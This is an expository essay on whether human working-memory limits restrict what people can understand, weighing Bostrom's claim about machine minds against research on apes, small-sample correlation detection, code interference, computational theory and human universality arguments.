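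So the experiments show that a chimpanzee can remember where about five items were, which is as many as most people can, but they don't show that chimpanzees have a larger working memory than people. That is still a problem for the view that a larger working memory made humans intelligent, because the two species hardly differ on this task. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that chimpanzees do much worse on most other memory tasks, and that their own theory is about more than the number of items.

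### Special abilities, language and culture

In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that there is a real break between human and animal minds. They said that animals notice when two things look alike, but only humans reason systematically about the roles things play in a relation. A person can see that a general and a surgeon face the same problem, even though an army looks nothing like a scalpel. On this view, giving a chimpanzee more memory would not help it much, because it lacks the right way of representing relations.

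Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that apes, and some birds, can learn to match one relation with another, such as by picking a pair of different objects to go with another pair of different objects. Penn and colleagues doubted that such successes require an understanding of the relation, because an animal might notice only that a pair of identical objects looks less varied than a pair of different ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi's stronger reply to theories that name one special ability is that people are better than apes at mathematics, making tools and understanding one another, and an ability that evolved for one of these would not obviously help with the rest. This argument is weakest against reasoning about relations, which is useful for all three.

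The effects of learning symbols complicate the capacity explanation. Chimpanzees are much better at matching relations after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four succeed at some relational tasks only when given words for the relations. Learning a token doesn't enlarge a chimpanzee's brain, but Cantlon and Piantadosi think it packs a relation into a single chunk, which leaves more room for everything else. If so, the improvement comes from a better representation, and capacity is needed mainly to explain why humans can learn so many more symbols.

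In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan et al. (2026) give language a much larger role. They describe a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Almost every child can learn number words, though hardly anyone could invent them. The best evidence comes from people with limited access to language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with mindreading and spatial reasoning. People without number words have trouble with exact quantities, even if everyone around them uses numbers. These people presumably have an ordinary human capacity, so capacity alone isn't enough to produce these abilities.

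Adults who lose language after a stroke often do worse on nonverbal reasoning tests, but they seem to understand other people's thoughts about as well as before. Lupyan et al. infer that children need language to learn to understand other people's thoughts, but that adults can do it without language. Evelina Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that language is for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it, partly because the brain's language regions show little activity while people do arithmetic or think about other minds. Lupyan et al. reply that language can shape an ability during childhood even if the adult brain later handles the two separately, a possibility that brain scans of adults can't rule out.

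People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could do calculus. Culture explains this difference and none of the biological theories can, because what changed was the stock of concepts that each generation could learn from the one before. Cantlon and Piantadosi don't dispute this, but they argue that a species needs some inherited advantage before it can benefit from culture in this way, since an ape raised among people still doesn't learn what a child learns. Greater capacity could plausibly be that advantage, particularly as the human brain has grown across most of its outer layer rather than in one special region. But Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly. Without an independent measure, it is too easy to explain every human success by saying that humans have more capacity.

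### From apes to machines

Bostrom's comparison with apes relies on brain structures for language, which is closer to Penn's view than to Cantlon and Piantadosi's. If Penn is right, the comparison supports the claim about better representations but provides little evidence about capacity. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, it supports the claim that more capacity can lead to new kinds of thought, at least in the case of apes and humans.

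Extending this from humans to machines requires further assumptions. Besides having a larger working memory, humans learn faster, remember more and control their attention better than apes do, so comparing the two doesn't show what a machine would gain by improving on people only in the number of items it could hold. There may also be no second threshold like the first. Even if being able to relate four things reveals many important patterns, being able to relate twenty may not reveal another large group.

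People can also make up for a small working memory in ways that apes can't. A person can use pencil and paper to work out a five-way interaction, then teach the method to someone else. Because people already have notation, libraries and one another's help, a machine with a larger working memory could have a much smaller advantage over them than early humans had over other apes.

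## Is a small working memory an advantage?

Bostrom treats more working memory as an obvious improvement. But the human brain has an enormous long-term memory, so it is odd that it evolved to keep only four items in mind. Some researchers think that a small working memory is better for certain purposes, or that it is a drawback that comes with some more valuable ability. If they are right, a mind with a larger working memory might gain little from it, or might have to give something up.

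People with larger working memories tend to do better on reasoning tests, so a small one can't be better for everything. To explain how it could still be an advantage, we have to identify a task it helps with or a drawback of a larger one.

### Noticing correlations

In *Through a narrow window* (1995), the psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that people who can consider only a few observations are more likely to notice a real correlation. If two things have a true correlation of 0.6, the correlation in a sample can be at most 0.4 higher, because correlations can't exceed 1, but it can be as much as 1.6 lower. A few large underestimates balance many small overestimates, so a typical sample shows a stronger correlation than the true one. The effect is greater in smaller samples.

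Suppose that half of all mornings are cloudy and half of all afternoons are wet. On 80% of days the two agree, so that rain follows cloud or a dry afternoon follows a clear morning. For yes-or-no variables like these, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a is the number of cloudy mornings with wet afternoons, b cloudy with dry, c clear with wet, and d clear with dry. Over many days, φ is 0.6. Someone who remembers only the last seven days might recall three that were cloudy then wet, three that were clear then dry, and one that was cloudy then dry. For her, φ is 9/12, or 0.75.

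| Days out of seven that agree | Chance | φ in her sample |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 1 |
| 6 | 37% | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 28% | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| 4 or fewer | 15% | 0.4 at most |

She has a 58% chance of seeing a stronger link than the real one. Kareev calculated in *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000) that when φ is above 0.5, samples of five to nine observations are the most likely to exaggerate the correlation. That range matches Miller's estimate of working memory capacity, but more recent estimates are lower. With four observations, the chance in the weather example drops to 45%.

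Kareev, Lieberman and Lev (1997), in *Through a Narrow Window*, tested the idea in two experiments. The first compared 112 people with different working memory capacities, and the second gave 144 people samples of different sizes. In both, people with less capacity or smaller samples thought the correlation was more extreme, and they also made more accurate predictions. Exaggeration can help with prediction because it can lead people to choose the likelier outcome every time. If rain follows 80% of cloudy mornings, someone who always predicts rain after one is right 80% of the time, while someone who knows the true figure and so predicts rain on only 80% of those mornings is right 68% of the time.

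In 2005, Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that Kareev had considered only cases where a correlation exists. Small samples also produce strong correlations between unrelated things. Suppose someone considers 1,000 pairs of things, of which 50 are linked as strongly as cloud and rain and the rest are not linked at all. She concludes that two things are linked if they agree, or disagree, on enough days.

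| Rule for noticing a link | Real links noticed, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 7 days | 29 | 119 |
| 21 of 28 days | 41 | 12 |
| 24 of 28 days | 16 | fewer than 1 |

With seven days, four out of five of the links she notices don't exist. With 28 days and a sensible threshold, she finds more real links and has a tenth as many false alarms. She finds more real links with the small sample only if she requires the same proportion of agreement for both samples, as in the last row.

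Richard Anderson and three colleagues mostly agreed with Juslin and Olsson. Kareev replied in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* that his conclusion holds whether or not one calculates how likely a link is to be real, given the sample. He may be right about situations where missing a link does serious harm and a false alarm does little. An animal that avoids a harmless berry loses one meal, but one that misses the link between a berry and illness may die. However, someone who remembers 28 days can lower her threshold, or look at only the last seven, whenever that would be better, while someone who remembers only seven can't recover the other 21.

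### Learning from small pieces

Children who grow up with a language usually end up speaking it better than people who start as adults, even though adults have better memories. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport suggested that children do better partly because they take in less at a time, a hypothesis she called "less is more".

A sign in a sign language might have three parts, such as a hand shape, a movement and a location, and describe an event with three aspects. An adult who remembers the whole sign and event has to work out which parts mean what. Any part or combination of parts could stand for any aspect or combination of aspects, which gives seven possibilities on each side and 49 possible pairings. A child who notices only one part and one aspect at a time has nine pairings to consider. If the language builds its signs from small meaningful parts, the right pairings are among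 those nine.

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea in 1993 with a neural network that learned to predict the next word in artificial sentences. Some had nested clauses, such as "boys who the dog chases run", where the network has to remember "boys" to predict "run" rather than "runs". The network failed when Elman gave it the full mixture of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when he started with simple ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture if he erased its memory of earlier words after every three or four words at first, then gradually lengthened the interval. Elman argued that a short memory led the network to learn simple patterns first, which it could then use to learn longer ones.

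In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce this benefit and couldn't. Their networks learned just as well when trained on complex sentences from the start. When they made the language more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences hurt learning. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture because its initial connections were too weak. They also pointed out that such networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so there is no need to limit the networks' memory.

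This leaves Newport's hypothesis without its best-known demonstration, though networks of this kind may be poor models of children. Children also differ from adult learners in other ways, such as spending more hours with the language and having no first language to interfere with it. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it explains why a learner might benefit from starting with a small working memory, not why adults should still have one. Elman's network had its full memory by the end of training.

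### The cost of comparing items

A mind that holds more items has more ways to combine them. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, and n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order them.

| Items | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 9 | 36 | 502 | 362,880 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | about 2.4 × 10^18 |

A mind that could check a thousand orderings a second would need 24 milliseconds to check every ordering of four items, six minutes for nine, and 77 million years for twenty.

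In *The Epic of Personal Development and the Mystery of Small Working Memory*, Glassman (2005) suggests that a much larger working memory might bring "combinatorial chaos", and that with a much smaller one people could learn only isolated facts by rote. He thinks the limit is close to a constant of nature, because similar numbers turn up in other species. Rats can collect food from all eight arms of a maze without entering any arm twice, but they make mistakes in mazes with 12 or 17 arms. People scored about as well as rats when Glassman and his students asked them to do similar tasks in mazes with 8, 13 or 17 arms, choosing arms in no particular order.

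These results are weak evidence about working memory. Rats can finish a maze accurately even after an experimenter interrupts them for hours, and people can do so after 15 minutes of distraction. Working memory doesn't last that long, so both must rely on some other kind of memory. The similarity between rats and people may not reflect how much either can hold in mind.

The more basic problem is that a mind doesn't have to try every combination. A cook with twenty ingredients doesn't consider every order in which she could add them. If a mind compares only pairs, the work grows slowly enough to be manageable. Twenty items have about 32 times as many pairs as four, and a brain can make many comparisons at once. The work becomes unmanageable only if holding an item in mind automatically means testing it in every group or ordering, and nobody has shown that human working memory does this.

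How much a faster machine would gain also depends on whether the task requires comparing pairs of items or checking all their orderings. In the time a person takes to compare all the pairs among four items, a machine a million times faster could compare all the pairs among about 3,500. But in the time the person takes to check all the orderings of four items, the machine could check all the orderings of only ten.

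In 1987, the psychologist James MacGregor argued that a small capacity makes it efficient to find things in memory. Someone looking for one of n items could check them one at a time. She could instead sort them into g groups, check the g labels, and then check the n/g items in the right group. That takes g + n/g checks. The number of checks is smallest, at 2√n, when g = √n.

| Items | Checks without groups | Checks with the best grouping |
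|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Grouping saves effort only with more than four items. If the search instead stops at the right label or item, it takes an average of (n + 1)/2 checks without groups and √n + 1 with them, so grouping helps only above about six items. A memory that holds about four to six separate items and puts anything more into groups would therefore be efficient.

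Donald Dirlam had reached a similar number in 1972 for items sorted into groups within groups. By his reasoning, finding one item among a million takes an average of about 25 checks if each group has three or four members, 28 if each has seven, and 48 if each has twenty.

Both calculations explain why people might organise their memories into small groups, but not why someone couldn't hold nine items at once. A person with room for nine could still divide them into three groups of three. The penalty for slightly larger groups is also small, so it would have created little selection pressure. And both calculations assume that the search goes through items one at a time, whereas a computer that has an item's address can go directly to it, however many others there are.

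### Codes that share parts

Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was a coincidence. Frankland, Webb and colleagues disagree in *No Coincidence, George*, arguing that people have a small working memory because they are good at dealing with things they haven't seen before.

They explain this with the coloured-squares task. A brain with a separate code for every combination of ten colours and ten places would have to learn 100 codes. If it instead had ten codes for colours and ten for places, and bound a colour to a place whenever a square appeared, it would need only 20. It could also represent a purple square at the lower left without ever having seen one. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. Five features with ten values each require 50 shared codes, or 100,000 separate ones.

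Shared codes are even more useful if similar things have similar codes. A person who has learned that red berries are poisonous will then be wary of orange ones too, because the code for orange resembles the code for red. If the codes for colours were unrelated, she would have no more reason to avoid orange berries than blue ones.

The same properties make it harder for her to remember several items and keep them apart. Binding each colour to its place helps only partly, because the bindings overlap. Webb, Frankland and colleagues, in *The relational bottleneck as an inductive bias for efficient abstraction*, give the example of two blue objects, one at the upper left and one at the lower right. Both bindings use the code for blue, so they interfere with each other. Similar codes make errors more likely, since a little noise can turn red into orange.

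This gives a reason for the interference that Oberauer thinks limits working memory. A brain could avoid the interference by using a separate code for every combination, but then it couldn't represent new combinations.

### Distance between codes

Frankland and colleagues make the trade-off precise with information theory. They treat each code as a string of binary digits and measure the distance between two codes by counting the places where they differ. Noise sometimes flips digits, and a receiver corrects the errors by choosing the nearest valid code. If any two codes differ in at least d places, the receiver can always correct up to (d − 1)/2 flips, rounded down.

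Two systems could each assign 15-digit codes to 16 shades. In the ordered system, the first code is fifteen 0s, and each later code changes one more 0 to a 1. In the unordered system, the codes are as different from one another as possible.

| | Ordered codes | Unordered codes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring shades | 1 | 8 |
| Distance between the first and last shades | 15 | 8 |
| Flips the receiver can always correct | 0 | 3 |

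If each digit has a 5% chance of flipping, the receiver picks the wrong shade less than 1% of the time with unordered codes. With ordered codes, a flip in either of two digits turns a middle shade into one of its neighbours, and at least one of the two flips about 10% of the time. But only ordered codes record which shades are alike, so what the receiver learns about one shade can carry over to the next, and when she picks the wrong shade, it is usually close to the right one.

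The ordered system is therefore worse if any mistake counts as a failure, and better if small mistakes matter less than large ones or if new shades keep appearing. Experiments on working memory show people arbitrary new combinations, which call for shared codes, but then score them on whether they identify the exact item.

In the paper's example, the codes are 1,000 digits long, and placing 1,000 of them in order along a line leaves neighbours only one digit apart. Frankland and colleagues compare this with the Singleton bound, a theoretical maximum of K − log₂N + 1 for N codes of K digits, or about 991 here. That bound overstates how far apart unordered codes can be, because binary strings can't all differ in that many places. Among any three, at least two must agree in at least a third of their places, and the closest two of 1,000 strings can differ in at most about 500. The contrast is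 therefore between about 500 and 1, which is still large enough for their argument.

### From one item to many

Mistakes can happen with a single item, and each further item makes them more likely because the items crowd together. If someone picks four colours at random from a colour wheel, each is an average of 45 degrees from its nearest neighbour. With eight colours the average is 22.5 degrees, and with twenty it is 9.

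Frankland and colleagues simulated this with 65,536 items, each combining one of 256 values of one feature, such as colour, with one of 256 values of another, such as position. They joined the two features of each item in advance. One test was to pick which of two items was more similar to a third, and the other was to identify one item in a set of up to 256. They varied how far the similarity between values extended.

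A moderate amount of similarity gave nearly perfect scores on the first test. On the second, any increase in similarity reduced the score, especially for large sets. With almost no similarity, the simulated mind could identify any of 256 items, which takes 8 bits. As similarity increased, its scores for sets of every size fell to at most about 3 bits, which is enough to distinguish eight items.

The researchers also built a neural network that stores a display by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. They based its codes on brain cells that respond to places in a regular grid, and on how finely people can distinguish colours and positions. The network detected colour changes almost perfectly with up to three or four squares, but quickly got worse with more. The same design identified tones up to a limit of about 2.5 bits and counted up to three dots with almost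 no errors. Miller compared these three abilities, and a single model that reproduces all three limits is better evidence than a separate explanation for each.

Frankland and colleagues conclude that the trade-off applies to any finite information processor, and propose to call it Miller's Law. They write it as

(representational efficiency)^k × (processing efficiency) ∝ c.

Representational efficiency is how many states of the world a mind can represent with codes of a given length, and processing efficiency is how many separate items it can handle at once. The formula implies that a mind with more of one kind of efficiency will have less of the other. It does not imply that every mind will end up handling four items, because it leaves the values of k and c open.

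The size of the limit depends on assumptions that need not hold for another mind. The analysis keeps the length of the codes fixed. Longer codes can be further apart, and the researchers accept that extra length could offset the effect of similarity. Networks like theirs can also store more unrelated patterns in their connections as the number of units grows, though overlap between patterns lowers that capacity. The network matched human scores partly because the researchers gave it human precision for colours and places.

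The trade-off also depends on noise. Without any, the simulated mind could do well on both tests by using extremely narrow similarity, because even a tiny difference would show which of two items was closer. The researchers discovered this by accident, when an earlier version of the simulation produced the trade-off without added noise because the computer rounded very small numbers. They take this as a sign that no physical machine could be precise enough to escape the trade-off. The accident shows how little noise is needed, but they have left the full analysis for a later version of the paper.

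Evidence that words and pictures count towards the same three to five items is harder to reconcile with the theory. If overlapping codes cause the limit, people should hold more when half the items are words and half are pictures, because the two have little in common. Frankland and colleagues could reply that both still share codes for when and in what order they appeared. An experiment that varied only how much the items overlap, and not how easily people can rehearse or group them, would test the theory better than another model that reproduces a limit of four items.

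The theory fits the effects of chunking and practice. A familiar word has its own code, distinct from the codes for other words, so it interferes less than a new string of letters would. With enough practice, people can form such codes for other combinations they often meet. This would explain why SF became so good at remembering digits without becoming any better at remembering consonants. When people have no ready-made code, they can deal with one item at a time, which prevents interference but takes longer.

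### The relational bottleneck

Webb and colleagues connect this account with research on how people learn abstract patterns from a few examples. A dog, a cat and another dog form the same pattern as a plane, a car and another plane. To recognise this, a person has to ignore what the objects are and notice only that the first and third are the same. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes only the relations between objects, not the objects' own features, to the part of a system that reasons.

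In one network of this kind, the emergent symbol binding network, one part represents what objects look like, and another, which does the reasoning, represents their roles in a pattern. A separate memory links the two. The reasoning part never receives an object's appearance, only what it retrieves from memory when a new object resembles an earlier one. The network can learn some patterns from as few as four examples. When researchers trained it on five shapes and tested it on 95 others, it still recognised the patterns, while standard networks did badly. It also learned to count much as children do, slowly up to about five and then quickly.

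Webb and colleagues suggest that the same design may help to explain why working memory is small. If a mind can put any object into any role, it has to use the same codes for many objects and roles, and the temporary links between them can interfere with one another. The experiments with patterns and counting show the benefit of this design. The evidence for the interference comes from Frankland and colleagues' work, but several researchers worked on both papers, so Frankland's paper is not independent support for Webb's.

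### What another mind could change

These explanations have very different implications for a mind that isn't human.

| Possible reason for a small capacity | What could relax the limit |
|---|---|
| Active neurons use scarce energy | A larger power supply |
| More items mean more combinations to check | Faster hardware, or a more selective search |
| Small samples make real links more noticeable | A lower threshold, or using only part of a larger memory |
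| Small pieces are easier to learn from | Starting with a small memory and enlarging it |
| Shared codes interfere with one another | Longer codes, less noise, and separate codes for familiar items |

A machine could overcome the first four if it had enough resources or could change how it used its memory. The last is harder to escape, because a mind that gave up shared codes entirely would lose much of its ability to deal with new things. Some AI models already show signs of similar interference. But even if the trade-off affects every mind, it can be much milder for some than for others. A machine with longer codes and less noise might keep forty new items apart where a person can manage four.

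Even if four items is the best number for people, that depends on how useful extra capacity would be to them and what resources it would take. Suppose the value of one more item is inversely proportional to the number a mind already holds, and the resources used are proportional to the number of pairs it has to compare. If the best number is four and each comparison then takes a hundredth of the resources, the best number rises to about 38. These assumptions are made up, but any similar calculation will give different answers for a brain and a computer in a data centre.

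A machine could also keep an exact record in separate codes and use shared codes only for reasoning, much as a person does with a notebook. Digits on paper don't interfere with one another, however many there are. But to see how several new items in the record fit together, the machine would have to bring them back into shared codes, where they could interfere again.

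## Would more working memory change what a mind can think, or only how fast?

Bostrom never sets out his remark about working memory as an argument, but a strong version of it would go like this:

1. Some relations show only when enough of their parts are in mind together.
2. People can keep only a few parts in mind together.
3. So there are relations that people cannot see.
4. A mind with more working memory could keep the parts of some of these relations in mind together.
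5. So it could see relations that people cannot see, however long they think.

The last four words make this a claim about what is possible in principle. Psychologists disagree about how many parts people can keep in mind, but they agree that the number is small. Chunking lets people recall more, but not compare more at once. The weak point is the word "only" in the first premise, because someone who can't take in all the parts together might still find the relation another way, such as by working through it in steps.

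### Two white squares

In *Getting the Picture*, the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2024) imagine an agent looking at a grid of black and white squares. She knows the colour of every square but not what the picture shows. To learn more, she loads some of what she knows into working memory, draws a conclusion, and adds it to her knowledge. If she loads "the number of white squares is even" and "the number of white squares is prime", she concludes that there are two white squares, because two is the only even prime.

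Suppose the grid has nine squares. The first fact means that 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 of them are white, and the second means that 2, 3, 5 or 7 are. Only two fits both, but an agent with room for one fact could switch between them forever without working that out. Akerlof and colleagues prove that such an agent can never learn anything new about the picture, while an agent with room for every square can work out everything about it in a single step.

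People are somewhere in between. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives more detail about where. It describes a Mr Stitch, who is choosing between two suits and cares equally about quality and fit.

| | Suit 1 | Suit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10 | 2 |
| Fit | 3 | 8 |

If he has room for four numbers, he sees at once that Suit 1 is better. If he has room for two, he needs three steps. He compares the qualities and stores the result that Suit 1 is 8 ahead. He compares the fits and stores the result that Suit 1 is 5 behind. Then he loads both results and concludes that Suit 1 is 3 ahead overall. If he has room for only one number, he can never decide.

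With room for two facts, he also needs the right concepts. If he can think "better" and "worse" but not "8 ahead", he learns that Suit 1 has better quality and a worse fit, and gets no further. Akerlof and colleagues prove that an agent with room for two facts and a rich enough set of concepts can work out everything there is to know about a picture, though some conclusions may take a great many steps. They call working memory and concepts substitutes.

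If people are like this agent, the first premise is false as it stands. Seeing a relation requires having all its parts in mind at once unless an available concept can summarise some of them. The number of concepts needed depends on the relation. Suppose the light that is on whenever an odd number of its switches are up had forty switches instead of five. Someone with room for two facts could go along the row, remembering only whether the number of switches up so far is odd or even. This would take 39 steps and, if "odd among the first ten" counts as a different concept from "odd among the first eleven", 76 concepts. If coin tosses had determined whether the light was on for each combination of switches, the obvious method would need a concept for every possible pattern of the first two switches, the first three, and so on up to the first 39, which is about a trillion concepts.

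The model also exaggerates the benefits of a large memory, because it assumes that an agent sees every consequence of whatever she has loaded. People can hold all the relevant facts in mind without seeing what follows from them. The basic rules of arithmetic fit into a few lines. If the assumption were true, anyone who kept them in mind would see immediately that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, yet mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it.

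### Does more memory solve more problems?

Cantlon and Piantadosi defend the first premise with computational results as well as evidence from animals and children. In one of their models, a learner looks for a short program that generates a sequence of letters, such as "repeat abb three times" for "abbabbabb". A program shorter than the sequence captures a pattern that the learner can continue, but if no such program exists, the learner can only memorise the letters.

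Cantlon and Piantadosi compared the length of every possible sequence with the length of the shortest program that produces it. For very short sequences, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence. Shorter programs appeared only once the learner could hold more than four or five items. The simplest case is the repetition in ABAB, which nobody could detect from AB or ABA. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that even ideal learners who could hold fewer items would find little structure in the world.

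The exact threshold depends on the model's operations, such as repeating and reversing, since a different set would make different programs short. More importantly, the threshold is roughly at the current capacity of human working memory. The result may help explain why a species gains so much by going from three items to five, but it doesn't show that there is another threshold at twenty or forty.

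Cantlon and Piantadosi think that some patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. A repeating block of 20 letters is a possible example, because someone has to see at least 40 letters to notice the repetition. But a person with a pencil can find this pattern by writing the sequence in rows of one letter, then again in rows of two, then three, and so on. When she gets to rows of 20, every column contains the same letter all the way down.

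They also cite two theorems about computers. One is that a machine whose memory grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log n) for an input of n symbols, can recognise only regular patterns, for which a fixed amount of memory is enough. Alternating a's and b's are a regular pattern, but a run of a's followed by exactly as many b's is not, because the machine has to count the a's, and the count for a long enough run will exceed any fixed memory. The other, the space hierarchy theorem, is that computers with more memory can solve more problems. Many other improvements to a Turing machine, by contrast, such as a second tape, don't enable it to solve anything new.

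Neither theorem applies to an increase from four items to forty, because both are about how memory grows with the size of the problem.

| Memory | Places for 100 symbols | Places for 10,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at four | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed at forty | 40 | 40 |
| One place per symbol | 100 | 10,000 |
| The number of symbols squared | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

The space hierarchy theorem implies that a computer with the memory in the last row can solve problems that one with the memory in the third row can't. The theorem doesn't separate the first two rows. A machine with forty places can count further and follow deeper nesting than a machine with four, but both are limited to regular patterns. Multiplying a growing memory by ten adds no new class of problems, because the smaller machine can use symbols that each stand for ten of the old ones, much as Smith recoded binary digits.

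People with paper have an advantage over both fixed machines because they can use more paper for a longer problem. By the standard of these theorems, someone with four places in working memory and a supply of paper can do things that a mind with forty places and no paper cannot. If the second mind also gets paper, the two are equal by that standard.

### What people can do with paper

This question is one form of the main objection to the argument, that people are already universal. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) called digital computers universal machines because one can mimic any other machine that moves in steps between distinct states. Bostrom concedes that a person with enough paper and time could do a Turing machine's work, and critics infer that another mind could differ from that person's only in speed and patience.

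The physicist David Deutsch applies this to the idea that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he replies that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch adds that people could use technology to raise their speed and memory to the level of any other being in the universe.

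The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. He doubts that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Turing machines can do far more than machines with a fixed memory, but he points out that there is no similar jump above Turing machines, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. People could therefore understand what much faster minds had done, if only by replaying it in "extreme slow motion". He did, however, give superintelligence a qualified defence in a later debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought the concept incoherent.

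Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that to the extent that working memory is like a sheet of paper, people more or less have extra already, though it could be better connected to the brain. If working memory involves juggling ideas in some more complicated way, she saw no clear reason why machines would do much better.

Another objection is that "four chunks" understates people's capacity. A doctor who has "diabetes" in mind can easily think of its causes, symptoms and treatments, so her four chunks give her access to a great deal. But to compare the chunks' details, she has to hold the details themselves in mind, and they take up the same limited capacity.

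Universality doesn't settle the matter, however, because some very simple devices can carry out any computation if they have enough time and tape. If universality were enough to make two minds equal in every important respect, there would be no important difference between a mathematician and one of these devices.

Defenders of human universality usually mean that people are universal learners, which demands more than a universal brain. In *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid*, a forum writer called DragonGod argues that people can learn anything, using paper or a laptop when a concept is too large for their working memory. On this view, universal learning depends on a mind's software, so an ant could have a universal brain without being a universal learner. One commenter asked at what IQ this ability begins, and why ten more points would be decisive below that level but only save time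 above it. If the ability comes in degrees, people may be only part of the way up the scale. Otherwise there is a threshold, and nobody in the discussion explained where it lies.

### What paper leaves out

Paper stores facts but doesn't connect them. Someone reading page 47 of a notebook has to remember that there is a related note on page 3, or look for it.

How long looking takes depends on the task. Suppose someone has 200,000 cards, each with a six-digit number, and has to find the only two that match. She reads one card per second, without resting or making mistakes. If she can hold four numbers in mind, she can remember three and use the fourth place for the card she is reading. She goes through the rest of the cards, then starts again with the next three. With n cards and room for k numbers, this takes up to about n²/(2(k − 1)) seconds.

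| Numbers she can hold | Method | Longest time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rereading the cards | 211 years |
| 40 | Rereading the cards | 16 years |
| 200,000 | Reading the cards once | 2.3 days |
| 4 | Sorting the cards into piles | 16 days |

Everyone in the table handles cards at the same speed, so the difference between the first three rows comes entirely from memory. Ten times as much memory turns a task nobody could finish in a lifetime into one that takes 16 years. How much memory is enough depends on the number of cards, though. With a million cards, the person who can hold 40 numbers would need about 400 years.

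In the last row, she uses the tabletop as external memory. She sorts the cards into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles, and repeats this with the digit before it until she has sorted by all six. Matching cards are then next to each other. Someone with four places in working memory and a good method is far quicker than someone with forty who only rereads the cards.

But she can sort the cards only because she knows in advance what counts as a match. If she had 200,000 facts and were looking for two that were connected in a way nobody had thought of, she wouldn't know which piles to put them in, so she would have to compare every fact with every other, as in the first row.

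A mind with room for all 200,000 facts might not do any better. Storing them would take only a couple of days, but the mind would also have to notice the connection, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of facts. If related facts automatically reminded it of one another, it could be much faster than a person with cards. That would depend on how it encoded the facts as well as how many it could hold.

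Following a method is also much easier than discovering one. Akerlof and colleagues ask only whether some sequence of thoughts would lead their agent to the right conclusion, not whether she would choose that sequence. They note that to choose the best sequence, she would have to foresee the big picture she is trying to discover. The argument from universality has the same gap, because it shows that a person could run any program she was given but not that she would ever think of it.

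In principle, she could find it by brute force. Checking a formal proof requires only patience, so she could write out every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and check whether each one was a proof. She would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. But with an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings that are 100 symbols long, far too many to check in practice.

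Even with the right program, people are slow. In a sample dialogue in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, adding 34,957 and 70,764 takes about 30 seconds, and the answer is wrong by 100. At that speed, one person would need 950 years without sleep to do a billion such sums, which an ordinary processor can do in about a second. A million people sharing the work could finish in a little over eight hours, but only if no sum depended on the result of another.

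Deutsch accepts limits of this kind. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. For easier problems, he would have people use a computer that is fast enough. Someone who thinks more memory matters in practice can agree, because people would then be relying on the computer's speed and memory to get the answer.

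*Superintelligence 5* distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building other kinds of intelligence. The guide suggests that different kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually produce the others. The same could be true of people and machines. If people can build a machine that solves a problem, the problem is within their indirect reach, even if none of them could solve it directly.

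It is less clear that they would understand the solution. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a reply to Deutsch objecting that computing a result has little to do with being able to explain it to oneself. On this view, if a person needs a pencil to understand something, the understanding belongs to her and the pencil together, not to her brain alone. Deutsch could accept that, since he is interested in what people can achieve with their tools. But a fact in a notebook that nobody is reading is not part of anyone's thinking, so the objection somewhat weakens the claim that paper lets people think the same thoughts as a mind with more working memory.

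### Are some truths closed to people?

Philosophers have also debated whether some truths are permanently beyond human minds. Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. Dogs, for example, are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, though he believes a natural explanation exists.

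Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People can understand something by having a true theory about it, or by having a theory that feels clear to them. They can have both kinds of understanding, only one of them, or neither.

| Can people find the true theory? | What can they grasp? | Example |
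|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Possibly quantum mechanics |
| No | A false theory | Current theories of consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone showed it to them | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

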